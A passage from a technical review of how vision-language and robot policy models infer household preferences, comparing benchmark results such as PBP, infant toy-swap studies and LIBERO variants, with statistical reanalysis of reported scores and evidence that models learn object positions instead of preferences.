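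PBP's new-scene condition gives the model a harder test but also better evidence. In the Bayesian example, the ideal learner was correct in new rooms about twice as often when two of its three recordings came from outside the flat. PBP may therefore understate how readily a model learns features of a room when it has seen only that room.

The variety could also make the models look worse in this comparison. Three episodes in three homes with different objects are harder to follow than three episodes with the same orange and bed. The model has to recognise more things and find what the episodes have in common. If it fails, its accuracy drops even though it has learned nothing about any particular room. The text models' losses show that something other than appearance makes the new-scene condition harder.

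More demonstrations don't always help real models, though they would help an ideal learner on average. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to five, accuracy generally rose, but EILEV sometimes did worse with five than with three. They suggest that the extra frames acted as noise. Making the demonstrations more varied could have the same effect, even if their number stays at three.

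The objects also change with the room. In the same-scene condition, a model could succeed by remembering that the orange and the apple go on the bed, without recognising that both are fruit. That shortcut fails when a grape appears, whether or not the walls have changed colour. This applies to both text and video, because a text log names the objects.

The published prompt has a slot for a "scene description" of the current scene, but it doesn't specify whether a video model gets pictures or words there. If the model gets words, the test room's wallpaper cannot have confused it. Its difficulty would have to come from the demonstrations, or from matching what it saw in them to a written description of a different room.

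### Which samples each model solved

Xu and colleagues also plotted the outcome of each test sample in the same room and in a new room, and found that the video models succeeded on largely different samples in each. They take this as a sign that what these models learn works in the room where they learned it and fails elsewhere.

Low accuracy alone would produce much of this pattern. Let *p* be a model's accuracy in the same scene and *q* its accuracy in a new scene, and suppose that success in one condition has nothing to do with success in the other. Among the samples that the model solves at least once, the share that it solves in only one condition is then

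$$\frac{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}{p+q-pq}$$

For EILEV at the sequence level, *p* is 0.3753 and *q* is 0.3269. The numerator is 0.457 and the denominator 0.580, so chance would already put about 79 per cent of the solved samples in only one condition. The same calculation for the four models in the plot gives:

| Model | Sequence level | Option level |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (video) | 83% | 79% |
| EILEV (video) | 79% | 73% |
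| Gemini-3.1-Pro (video) | 58% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 (text) | 30% | 12% |

By chance alone, we would therefore expect the video models to succeed on largely different samples in the two conditions, whereas GPT-5.5 is right so often that its successes have to overlap. The video models' overlap would have to be lower than these figures imply to show that their successes depend on the scene, but the plot shows only coloured cells, without counts.

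In fairness to Xu and colleagues, a model that infers preferences reliably should show more overlap than chance, because some preferences are easier than others and the model should tend to get the easy ones right in both conditions. If EILEV's overlap really were at chance, its success would depend mostly on something that does not carry over between conditions. That could be the room, but it could also be which frames the model happened to receive or how it happened to process them.

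Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving a model two different sets of demonstrations from the same room and counting how often it solves the same samples with both. If the overlap were as low as it is between rooms, the change of room would not explain the low overlap.

The plot also shows some scenes on which every model failed in both conditions. One of these models, GPT-5.5, is a text model that was never shown the rooms, so the cause of its failures must be something in the log or the task, such as the objects involved. On the project page for the 2025 version, Xu, Yang and colleagues describe a similar plot for the earlier models and conclude more cautiously that it indicates "potential superficial learning". The 2026 plot also has a colour for "invalid data", though the dataset's documentation lists no errors or noise.

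### How far to trust the numbers

The scene-change table has no error bars. Xu and colleagues report a range over three runs for planning errors, but a similar range for accuracy would not show how much it depends on which samples were in the test. They also do not give the number of samples behind each accuracy figure, which readers would need to estimate that dependence.

We estimate that about 70 independent samples for each accuracy figure would be enough to distinguish Gemini's sequence-level fall of 16.1 points from chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Showing that Gemini fell further than GPT-5.5 would take about 550 samples per figure, and showing that it fell further than DeepSeek would take about 770. Comparing the same samples across conditions could lower these numbers, while having many samples from the same scene would raise them. The benchmark has 5,000 groups, so the larger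 samples are possible.

The older results may come from a smaller sample. GPT-4V's sequence-level accuracies of 39.42 and 37.50 per cent match 41 and 39 correct answers out of 104. If that was the sample, the drop is a difference of two answers. Larger samples could also give these percentages, so this is only a hint.

The figures for LLaVA-NeXT and EILEV are the same to two decimals in both versions of the paper, with and without demonstrations. Xu and colleagues seem to have carried these figures over and rerun only the newer models. If the prompt changed between versions, as the published prompts suggest, these two models were tested on a somewhat different question from the other three in the 2026 table.

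An appendix with results for older models contains a clearer inconsistency. PBP's ordinary test already varies the scene, so each model's ordinary and new-scene scores are identical in the main tables. The same is true for GPT-4V in the appendix, but for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, the ordinary score matches the same-scene score instead. For example, one table lists GPT-5.2's option-level accuracy of 89.78 per cent as its ordinary result, and the next lists it as its same-scene result. At least one of these labels must be wrong, unless the procedure for these three models was different.

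GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 also have identical new-scene scores of 86.57 per cent at the option level and 69.28 per cent at the sequence level. A match to two decimals at both levels looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

These mistakes matter because the older text models would otherwise help us judge how much a model loses without visual input. Taken at face value, the appendix shows DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 losing about 1 point each at the sequence level and GPT-5.2 losing 4. The newer text models lost 9 or 10. If the smaller losses are right, some models working from text apply a preference almost as well after the scene changes. But much of Gemini's drop may have nothing to do with vision if the larger losses are typical.

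### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published PBP scores for models newer than those in the 2026 paper. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests 54 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on inferring unstated preferences. But it uses long records of the daily lives of 42 users, so its results cannot show whether newer models do better when PBP changes the room.

Between the two versions of PBP, sequence-level accuracy from video rose by 28.8 points in the same scene and 14.6 points in new scenes, from GPT-4V to Gemini-3.1-Pro. Accuracy from text rose by 16.6 points in the same scene and 9.6 points in new scenes, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. If the scores are comparable despite the change of prompt, newer models improved with both video and text, and more so when the room and its objects stayed the same.

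## Tests that set the object against its place

In a conflict test, the preference and the cue predict different choices, so the model's choice can show what it learned instead of the preference, which a wrong answer in PBP does not show. Psychologists have given infants such a test since the 1990s. In it, someone repeatedly chooses an object, which then changes places with another one. Researchers have adapted the test for neural networks and VLMs, and they use similar swaps to test robot policies.

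### The toy swap

Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, showed infants an actor reaching repeatedly for one of two toys that sat side by side. Once the infants lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The infants then saw the actor reach to the same side for the other toy in some trials, and to the other side for the same toy in others. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so their looking time indicates whether they expected the actor to reach for the same toy or to the same side.

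Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy. Five-month-olds did too, though the effect was weaker. The pattern disappeared when an inanimate object about the size of an arm, rather than a hand, touched the toy. In a further study, six-month-olds showed the pattern for a human hand but not for an inanimate object that grasped the toy with finger-like parts. Woodward concluded that infants distinguish human action from the motion of objects.

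If the actor always reaches for a ball on the left, every reach fits both "she wants the ball" and "she reaches to the left". More reaches would not help the infants choose between these explanations, just as more recordings from a single flat would not help a model. If the infants expect her to reach for the ball after the toys swap places, they must have favoured explanations about objects before the experiment began. The toy swap therefore measures a learner's prior odds, and a learner could pass it even if it learns poorly from varied evidence.

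Experience seems to affect these odds. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, describe an experiment with three-month-olds, who can barely reach for things. After practice at picking up toys with Velcro mittens, the infants expected an actor to keep choosing the same toy. Without the practice, they had no expectation. It also matters whether the agent had a choice. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reports that infants expected an agent to return to its old object only if the other object had also been present in earlier trials. Otherwise, they looked about equally at both outcomes.

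Later experiments cast some doubt on the original finding. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, list many successful variations, including some with pointing or lifting hands and some with non-human agents. But they note that in Woodward's test events the new toy always stood in the old place. An infant might look longer when the hand reached for the new toy because the hand went where the infant was already looking. Sirois and colleagues therefore showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of old and new toy with old and new place. Total looking time did not differ reliably across the four combinations. When the hand took its familiar path, the infants looked more at the familiar place, whichever toy was there.

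The result also depends on when researchers measure. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) recorded where infants looked before the hand arrived, and found that they expected it to follow its old path rather than reach for the old toy. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* found that nine-month-olds' looking time after the event depended on the object, while their predictive glances followed the place, though less clearly. Of the age groups tested, only 36-month-olds and adults based their predictions on the object. A learner can therefore register which object someone chose and still expect the next movement to go to the old place.

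### The swap as a test for machines

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned the toy swap into a test for neural networks. The videos show a grid from above, with a simple shape as the agent and two other shapes as objects. In eight familiarisation trials, the agent starts from the same spot and moves to the same object, which stays in roughly the same place. The two objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to the same object as before, now in its new place, and in the unexpected ending it goes to the other object, which is now in the old place.

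The network predicts each test video step by step, and its largest error is the measure of surprise. It gets a pair of endings right if this error is larger for the unexpected ending, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues created 1,000 pairs for this task and tested three networks.

| Network | What it predicts | How it processes the eight trials | Score | What it tended to expect |
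|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | The agent's next move | As separate moments, which it averages | 26.3% | The old place |
| BC-RNN | The agent's next move | As ordered sequences | 48.3% | The closer object |
| Video-RNN | The next video frame | As ordered sequences | 47.6% | The closer object |

Behaviour cloning (BC) is learning to reproduce an agent's moves. An MLP is a simple network without memory, and an RNN (recurrent network) processes a sequence in order.

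BC-MLP's score is the lowest and the most informative. On 1,000 pairs, a network that guessed would nearly always score between 47 and 53 per cent. BC-MLP scored far below that range, so it must have picked up something from the videos that led it to the wrong ending. Each pair has only two endings, and in 73.7 per cent of pairs the network rated the ending at the old place as less surprising. A network that always followed the place would score zero. If BC-MLP followed the place in some pairs and guessed in the rest, it followed the place in about 47 per cent of all pairs.

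This is the clearest case so far of a network learning where someone goes instead of what they want. Gandhi and colleagues had trained all three networks on thousands of other episodes, including 10,000 in which an agent consistently chose one of two objects while their locations varied. That training should have discouraged the network from learning locations, but the objects in those 10,000 episodes were always very close to the agent. To pass the test, a network had to combine what it had learned about preferences from those episodes with what it had learned from others about moving across the grid.

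The two recurrent networks made a different mistake. In about 70 per cent of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had done before. Gandhi and colleagues had arranged the objects so that the preferred one was not consistently closer or farther away. If a network's choice depends only on distance, it will be right about 70 per cent of the time when the preferred object is closer and 30 per cent when it is farther away. These average out to 50 per cent, the same score as guessing, so Gandhi and colleagues found the bias only by examining the predictions.

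The two mistakes probably have different origins. BC-MLP learned its cue from the eight familiarisation trials, much as a VLM might learn one from the demonstrations in its prompt. The recurrent networks did not use what those trials showed about the agent, so their bias toward the closer object most likely came from training. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that these networks had trouble extracting the preference because the test sequences were longer than the training sequences. If so, they learned almost no preference from the trials, rather than the wrong one.

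### Infants and a Bayesian model on the same test

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave the benchmark to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object in the old place, as Woodward's results would predict. The effect appeared in a first experiment with 24 sessions (p = 0.040) and again in a preregistered one with 48 (p = 0.049). Both values are just below the usual 0.05 threshold, so they are modest support for the idea that infants expect agents to pursue objects. Of the three networks, BC-MLP again favoured the place, and the other two favoured neither the object nor the place.

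In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer matched infants more closely across the benchmark than the recurrent networks had, although its errors still revealed problems.

The best result came from a model that knew in advance what kind of thing a preference is. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, scored 99.7 per cent on the preference task. Their model assumes that every agent has goals, that the goals are objects, and that each agent has its own probability of choosing each object. At first it treats all objects as equally likely goals. If an agent has chosen object *k* in *n*ₖ out of *n* trials, and there are *G* objects, the probability that it will choose *k* next is

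$$P(\text{next goal}=k)=\frac{n_k+1}{n+G}$$

After eight trials in which the agent always chose the same one of two objects, this gives (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent then goes to that object, the probability the model assigns to that goal rises only from 0.9 to nearly 1, compared with a rise from 0.1 to nearly 1 if the agent goes to the other object. The model uses the size of this shift as one of its measures of surprise.

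To work out which object an agent is heading for, the model uses a planner that finds the cheapest route to each one. It then compares the agent's actual moves with those routes:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

Here π is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. *Q* is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, and β measures the agent's efficiency. When β is zero, the agent moves at random, and as β grows, it keeps more strictly to the lowest-cost route. The model learns both β and the preference from the familiarisation trials.

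None of these formulas contains a preference for a place. "The agent goes to the left" has a prior probability of zero, and no number of trials on the left could raise it. This explains why eight ambiguous trials are enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had ruled out the competing explanation by design, so the model never had to solve the problem that a VLM faces when given three recordings from one flat. They credit the model's success to this built-in knowledge. The same design would fail with a user who does care about places, such as one who wants whatever is in use kept on the left side of the desk.

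The Bayesian model also had an easier input, because it read the positions and identities of the shapes from data files that accompany the videos and did not have to extract them from the images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant that first converted 3D scenes into symbols did about as well on another version of the benchmark. They also tuned the final judgement on 220 synthetic episodes that included implausible endings, a kind of ending the networks had never seen in training. *AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark with 3D scenes, likewise found that a Bayesian planner generalised better than a neural network. That planner needed an accurate reconstruction of the scene and a built-in model of its physics, which a household robot will not always have.

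### Eight vision-language models

None of the networks above was a VLM. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested eight VLMs on a version of the toy swap. They made 200 short videos from simple icons, half with an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, and half with an inanimate one, such as a ball. The animate actor enters from the bottom of the screen and moves to one of two objects at the top. In the other videos, a pendulum pushes the inanimate actor, which stops near one of the two objects. After a grey screen, the objects reappear with their positions swapped.

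The models then chose between two pictures of what would happen next. For an animate actor, the correct picture shows it at the same object in the new place. For an inanimate actor, the correct picture shows it in the same place as before, because the pendulum will push it the same way. The models saw two frames per second, up to ten in all. Treger and Ullman also showed the videos to 200 adults, who watched one each.

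The first two columns of figures in the table give the number of correct answers out of 100. An asterisk marks a score that differs significantly from the human score. The last column, which we calculated from the other two, shows how much more often the model chose the old place for inanimate actors than for animate ones.

| | Animate: chose the same object | Inanimate: chose the same place | Difference in choices of the old place |
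|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58* | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37* | 94* | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53* | 50* | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48* | 49* | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35* | 60* | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41* | 47* | −12 |

Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini-3.1-Pro did not differ significantly from adults on either kind of video. GPT-5.2 reached the human level only for animate actors. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 63 for animate actors, 12 points below adults, but with 100 videos a gap of that size can easily fail to reach significance (p = 0.067).

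The models choose between two pictures, so every error on an animate actor is a choice of the old place. But a model that guesses will also choose the old place half the time, and on 100 videos it will usually score between 40 and 60. Only GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below that range, so only they clearly favoured the old place. Treger and Ullman write that six of the eight models scored between 35 and 53 on animate actors, but their results show five.

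GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same on animate actors but differed on inanimate ones. GPT-4o chose the old place 65 times for animate actors and 60 times for inanimate ones, so the kind of actor made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 63 times for animate actors and 94 times for inanimate ones. It treated the two kinds differently, but its tendency to choose the old place outweighed that difference in most of the animate videos. Its 94 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that always chose the old place would score 100 on inanimate actors without understanding pendulums.

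The scores near 50 are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen VL Max may have guessed, or they may have followed a cue unrelated to the right answer, as the recurrent networks did with distance. A model that tends to choose the first picture would also score about 50 if the correct picture came first half the time.

Some of the errors could come from perception. Suppose a girl walks to a cake on the left, and the model does not detect that the cake and a bag have since traded places. It may correctly infer that she wants the cake and still choose the picture of her on the left. Treger and Ullman checked whether the models could tell animate actors from inanimate ones, and the models were right 98 per cent of the time on average. To rule out a missed swap, researchers would also have to ask the models where each object stood after the swap.

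Gemini-3.1-Pro is the only model that was tested on both this task and PBP's main scene comparison, where it lost the most points at the sequence level. Here it chose the object over the place in 63 of 100 videos with animate actors, more than guessing would likely produce. It therefore does not generally attach people's choices to places, at least when the display is this simple, whatever caused its losses in PBP. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones in the table, so their current systems may not score as low as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o did.

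The actor in each video moves to an object only once, so this test, like Woodward's, measures what the models expect before they have evidence of whether the actor is moving to the object or to its place. For the same reason, the quarter of the adults who chose the old place for animate actors made a defensible choice.

Treger and Ullman also trained smaller networks to test whether information about animacy helps. Both the "cognitive" and the "naive" network had to predict whether an actor would go left or right, but only the cognitive one received a label marking each actor as "animate" or "inanimate". With 320 training examples, the cognitive network reached perfect accuracy and the naive one about 80 per cent. When they retrained both on new actors, the cognitive network was again perfect, while the naive one reached only 65 per cent. This is unsurprising, since the label indicates whether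 the prediction should follow the object or the place.

A further experiment made the comparison fairer by including the actor's earlier movement in the videos. An actor that moved by itself was animate, so the naive network could now infer the label. The cognitive network learned first to recognise animate actors and then to predict where they would go, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. The naive network learned to predict directly, and its accuracy rose from about 60 to 85 per cent as its training set grew. The cognitive network still had extra help, because its first stage included the correct label for each actor. But the result suggests that a network can learn the right rule more easily if it first learns the concept the rule depends on.

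### From two objects to a household

In the benchmark and the VLM test, the same object reappears after the swap, so a model can pass by remembering that one object, as it could in PBP's same-scene condition. According to *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, 13-month-olds can go further and extend a person's preference to other objects of the same kind, but they do not assume that another person shares it. A machine test could check for the same generalisation across objects by replacing the preferred ball with a different ball when the objects trade places.

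These tests also keep the surroundings the same, and infants do not reliably carry goals over when the surroundings change. Stojnić and colleagues gave their infants two other tasks about an agent's goals, in which the obstacles in the grid moved between familiarisation and test. They found no reliable expectation in either task and suggest that the infants may have taken the new layout for a different place, though each task had other complications. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment in which 10-month-olds carried over a person's goal only when the test took place in the same room, but they also describe studies that found the opposite. A learner that passes the toy swap may therefore still fail in PBP's new-scene condition.

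Testing sequence-level preferences would need a different kind of swap. Suppose a user always cleans the furniture before rearranging the kitchen utensils, and in every demonstration the furniture is closer to the starting point. "Clean first" and "start with whatever is closest" fit these demonstrations equally well. The test could put the utensils closer, so that a model that had learned the user's habit would still begin with the furniture, while one that had learned to go by distance would begin with the utensils. Distance is a good cue to test first because the two recurrent networks relied on it even though the familiarisation trials had not taught them to.

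## Changing one part of the scene at a time

PBP's new-scene condition changes the room, its layout and the objects together, so a fall in accuracy there could come from any of these changes. Other experiments change one part of a scene and keep the rest the same. New colours often do little harm in these experiments, but new positions can make a robot fail almost every time. Most of the experiments test VLAs, which learned their tasks in training, and the results depend heavily on what varied during training.

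### New colours

*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a VLM could still identify what a user likes after the objects changed colour. In a simulated home, an agent picked up one of ten objects, five foods and five toys. DeepMind's VLM, Flamingo, then answered the question "Would John Doe like this?" from the last image. Its prompt contained 30 labelled pictures, three of each object. In the "aligned" version, John Doe liked food and disliked toys. In the "arbitrary" version, he liked robots, planes, carrots, lemons and bananas, and disliked the other five objects.

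Sumers and colleagues then swapped the toys' colours and kept the prompt the same. Flamingo's accuracy went from 91 to 92 per cent for the aligned preferences and from 71 to 70 per cent for the arbitrary ones.

Recolouring left the rule intact because the rule is about kinds of object. A model that recognises an aquamarine plane as a "plane", and then applies "John Doe likes planes", will give the same answer as it would for any other colour. For the same reason, "fruit goes on the bed" should still hold when the apples are green instead of red. Recolouring would break a preference about colour itself, such as washing white clothes separately.

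The results for single toys allow a stricter check. John Doe liked the plane, but the arbitrary version gave it the colour of the car, which he disliked. He disliked the dice, but the same version gave them the purple of the robot, which he liked. A model that had learned colours from the example pictures would get both wrong. Flamingo relied on the object rather than its colour, since its accuracy went from 85 to 80 per cent for the plane and from 94 to 96 per cent for the dice. The aligned version has no such conflict, because the colours moved only among five toys, all of which John Doe disliked.

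But Flamingo had to infer very little, because the prompt stated the preference in words, for example "John Doe likes food", and the pictures covered all ten objects. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply a preference to recoloured objects, which is only part of what PBP requires.

Appearance can also change how a model classifies an object. Sumers and colleagues asked Flamingo, without giving it any examples, whether the object in each of some 10,000 images was food or a toy. It classified about 87 per cent as toys, although half the objects were food. The computer-generated fruit looked like toy fruit. A model that makes this mistake will leave the fruit off the bed even if it has learned the right preference. Including six labelled pictures in the prompt raised the share of "food" answers to 38 per cent.

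### New positions

The best evidence on positions comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, with differences in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice. Several VLAs succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. LIBERO-PRO changes one of five things:

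- **Objects:** their colour, texture or size changes, but they remain the same kind of object.
- **Positions:** an object involved in the task trades places with another one.
- **Wording:** the instruction says the same thing in other words.
- **Task:** the instruction asks for a different object or action.
- **Environment:** the surroundings change, for example to a different table.

The table shows each model's success rate as a percentage. We averaged the scores over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, using the figures in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). A dash means nobody reported a score.

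| Model | Objects | Positions | Wording | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 68 |
| π0 | 91 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 39 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 21 | 96 | 1 | 53 |
| MolmoAct | 76 | 2 | 86 | 2 | – |
| NORA | 71 | 0 | 86 | 0 | – |
| X-VLA | 79 | 1 | 97 | 7 | – |
| RageVLA s1 | 72 | 59 | 93 | 52 | 86 |

Moving the objects cuts the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from above 90 per cent to zero, and that of π0.5 to 21 per cent. The robots' behaviour suggests that the models learned where to reach rather than which object to pick up. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup.

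*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) found the same on a task with fruit. When the target and another object were swapped, the policy grasped the target in 3 of 18 episodes and went to the target's original position in the other 15. When the instruction named a peach instead of a pear, the arm still reached for the pear in all ten episodes.

The near-zero scores for new tasks are less trustworthy. Singh and Kanjilal explain that the usual software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A robot may receive the old instruction while the benchmark checks for the new goal. They cite a re-evaluation in which π0.5 succeeded 4 per cent of the time with the old instruction and 26 per cent with the new one. The position scores are not affected, because the instruction is still correct after the objects are moved.

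The high scores for changed objects and wording are also hard to interpret, because in both tests the target stays where it was in training. An arm that repeats a memorised movement will succeed without recognising anything, so OpenVLA's 93 per cent does not show that it can recognise a recoloured bottle. Flamingo could not rely on a memorised movement in the John Doe test, since it had to answer from a picture of whatever the agent was holding.

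### Fifty demonstrations in one layout

Singh and Kanjilal trace the collapse to the training data. Each LIBERO task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, which ties an object's identity to its place. "Reach for the salad dressing" and "reach for this spot" fit all 50 equally well, just as a user's preference and a feature of the room both fit recordings from one flat. Training a larger model on the same data adds no evidence to separate the two explanations.

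RageVLA is a small model built to test the idea. It was trained on about 130,000 new demonstrations, generated with objects and furniture in random places, and it receives an explicit list of objects and their positions. RageVLA s1 has 0.21 billion parameters, against OpenVLA's 7.5 billion, and succeeds 59 per cent of the time after objects move. Both the training data and the type of input changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

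Another of their tests shows that RageVLA s1 does use the positions it receives. They gave each object on the model's list another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, even though a memorised movement would have worked there.

LIBERO-PRO's overall score averages over all five changes, which hides complete failure on some of them. OpenVLA scores 0.52 out of 1 even though it completes no task in which objects moved or the goal changed. Singh and Kanjilal report 0.53 for π0.5 (the best earlier VLA), 0.72 for RageVLA s1 and 0.73 for a larger version. They also mention ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. ASPIRE succeeds almost every time on new positions and tasks, but it practises on other layouts first and receives depth information, so its results are only loosely comparable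 with the others.

RageVLA s1 does worse than π0.5 when the objects' appearance changes, scoring 72 per cent against 96. Singh and Kanjilal attribute this result, its weakest, to training data that varied positions but not colours or textures. An arm can ignore a new colour only if it goes to a remembered place instead of having to find the object. What makes a policy fail therefore depends on what stayed constant in its training and whether it needs to recognise the object.

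### Milder changes of layout

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran the same six VLAs on LIBERO-PRO and on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another extension of LIBERO. The models succeeded between 0 and 32 per cent of the time on LIBERO-PRO's position changes, but between 60 and 86 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Plus's layout changes.

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change the layout in different ways. According to *DIVA* (2026), the layout variants in LIBERO-Plus either add distracting objects or move the target. If the target stays in the same place, a memorised movement can still succeed. In LIBERO-PRO, another object often stands exactly where the target used to be, so the arm cannot succeed by returning there.

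How far the target moves also matters. Singh and Kanjilal moved only the target and found that π0.5 still succeeded in over 90 per cent of episodes at 7 centimetres, but in about 60 per cent at 14 centimetres and about 10 per cent or less at 28. Zhang and colleagues suggest that what the camera sees near the gripper can correct a movement slightly but not send the arm somewhere else.

Even so, layout remains one of the harder changes in LIBERO-Plus for recent models. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds 98.3 per cent of the time under new lighting and 93.3 per cent with new backgrounds, but 82.1 per cent with new layouts. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 86.8, 94.1 and 58.4 per cent for its policy on the same three changes, but its overall score of 87.8 per cent doesn't fit these figures. Weighting its scores by the numbers of variants listed in *DIVA* gives an overall score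 of only about 83 per cent, even assuming a perfect score on image noise.

An overall score can hide differences between factors. *GWM-VLA* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.1 per cent on LIBERO and 76.9 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. The drop could come from moderate losses on every factor or a large loss on one.

Which changes lower scores the most also varies between models. OpenVLA scored 28.5 per cent with new layouts but only 8.1 per cent with new lighting and 0.8 per cent with a new camera viewpoint. A new viewpoint is still difficult for the two 2026 policies, which scored 69.7 and 60.9 per cent. Viewpoint matters for PBP because its videos are in first person, so a new room also changes the camera angles.

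Moving an object irrelevant to the task can be enough to make a policy fail. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded with a distractor in one position and failed with it in another, while the target, instruction and camera stayed the same.

### New lighting and backgrounds

None of these VLAs received a demonstration at test time. *RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan et al., 2026) tested policies that did, on a real humanoid robot that put pens, tea bags and toy cars into a rack. The policy most like in-context learning was a version of π0.5 with a demonstration video placed before its usual input.

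This policy succeeded in 68 per cent of trials in the standard scene, 32 per cent under new lighting (47.1 per cent of its standard score) and 42 per cent with a new background (61.8 per cent). RoboDemo, which stores the demonstration in a separate memory, fell from 90 per cent in the standard scene to 46 per cent under new lighting and 76 per cent with a new background.

In 50 trials per condition, the policy with the video succeeded 34 times before any change, 16 times under new lighting and 21 times with a new background. Both drops are too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 16 and 21 could easily be chance.

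The policy's dependence on the standard scene may well be in its weights, rather than in what it learned from the video, because Ma and colleagues trained every policy in that scene only. Without a video, π0.5 succeeded in 32 and 38 per cent of trials under the same two changes. Adding the video produced no more successes under new lighting and two more with a new background, so the video cannot explain much of the failure.

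A larger test with demonstrations suggests that object positions are not the main problem. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave robots a video of a person doing a task and then changed the robot's scene in steps. They moved the objects, then replaced them with objects of the same kind that had a different look or shape, and finally replaced them with objects that work differently, such as a tap in place of a teapot. Across nine models, performance stayed stable until the last step and then collapsed.

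The results on the full set of 50 simulated tasks, which Ma and colleagues reprint, differ slightly. ACT, a policy that receives the video, succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time in the original scene, 82.0 per cent after the objects moved, 68.4 per cent with different-looking objects and 68.2 per cent with objects that work differently. In both versions, moving the objects did almost no harm, unlike in LIBERO-PRO, probably because the training data included scenes with moved objects, so the policy could not rely on an object's position to identify it.

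### Choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it

A VLA has to move correctly as well as choose correctly, so a failure after a layout change may come from its movement rather than its choice. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, shows this kind of failure by changing an object's mass. In one case, a white mug slipped from π0.5's gripper when its mass was increased from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. The instruction was the same and the arm chose the right mug, but it did not adjust how it lifted.

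Zhang and colleagues separate the choice of object from the movement by recording where the gripper first closes. On five LIBERO tasks in which the target traded places with another object, five of the six VLAs closed the gripper almost only at the target's original position. π0.5 reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes. These arms moved competently to the wrong object, so poor movement does not explain the failures.

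Under the milder layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.5 per cent of episodes but completed the task in only 60 per cent. For all six models, more than half of the failures came after a correct first grip. The arm may have dropped the object or taken it to the wrong place.

Both kinds of failure can occur together. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained SmolVLA to grasp five objects, each of which appeared in three of five areas of a table. When an object appeared in one of its other two areas, success fell from 44 per cent to zero. SmolVLA's grasping got worse, and it grasped anything in only 31 per cent of episodes instead of 57. Its choice of target got much worse, and the arm ended near the right object in 2 per cent of episodes instead of 100. Training with each object in three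 areas was not enough for SmolVLA to learn that an object can be anywhere.

A model can locate the right object and still reach for the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues measured which parts of the image π0.5 linked to the object's name, and found that this link followed the object to its new place even though the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction influences the movement by two routes, and they blocked each separately. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0 of 200, on a stricter count than before, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised them to 64. The instruction was also triggering a movement to a remembered place, and the arm usually made that movement instead of reaching for the object.

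π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route when the objects were in their original places. Both routes lead to the same spot in that arrangement, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the conflict.

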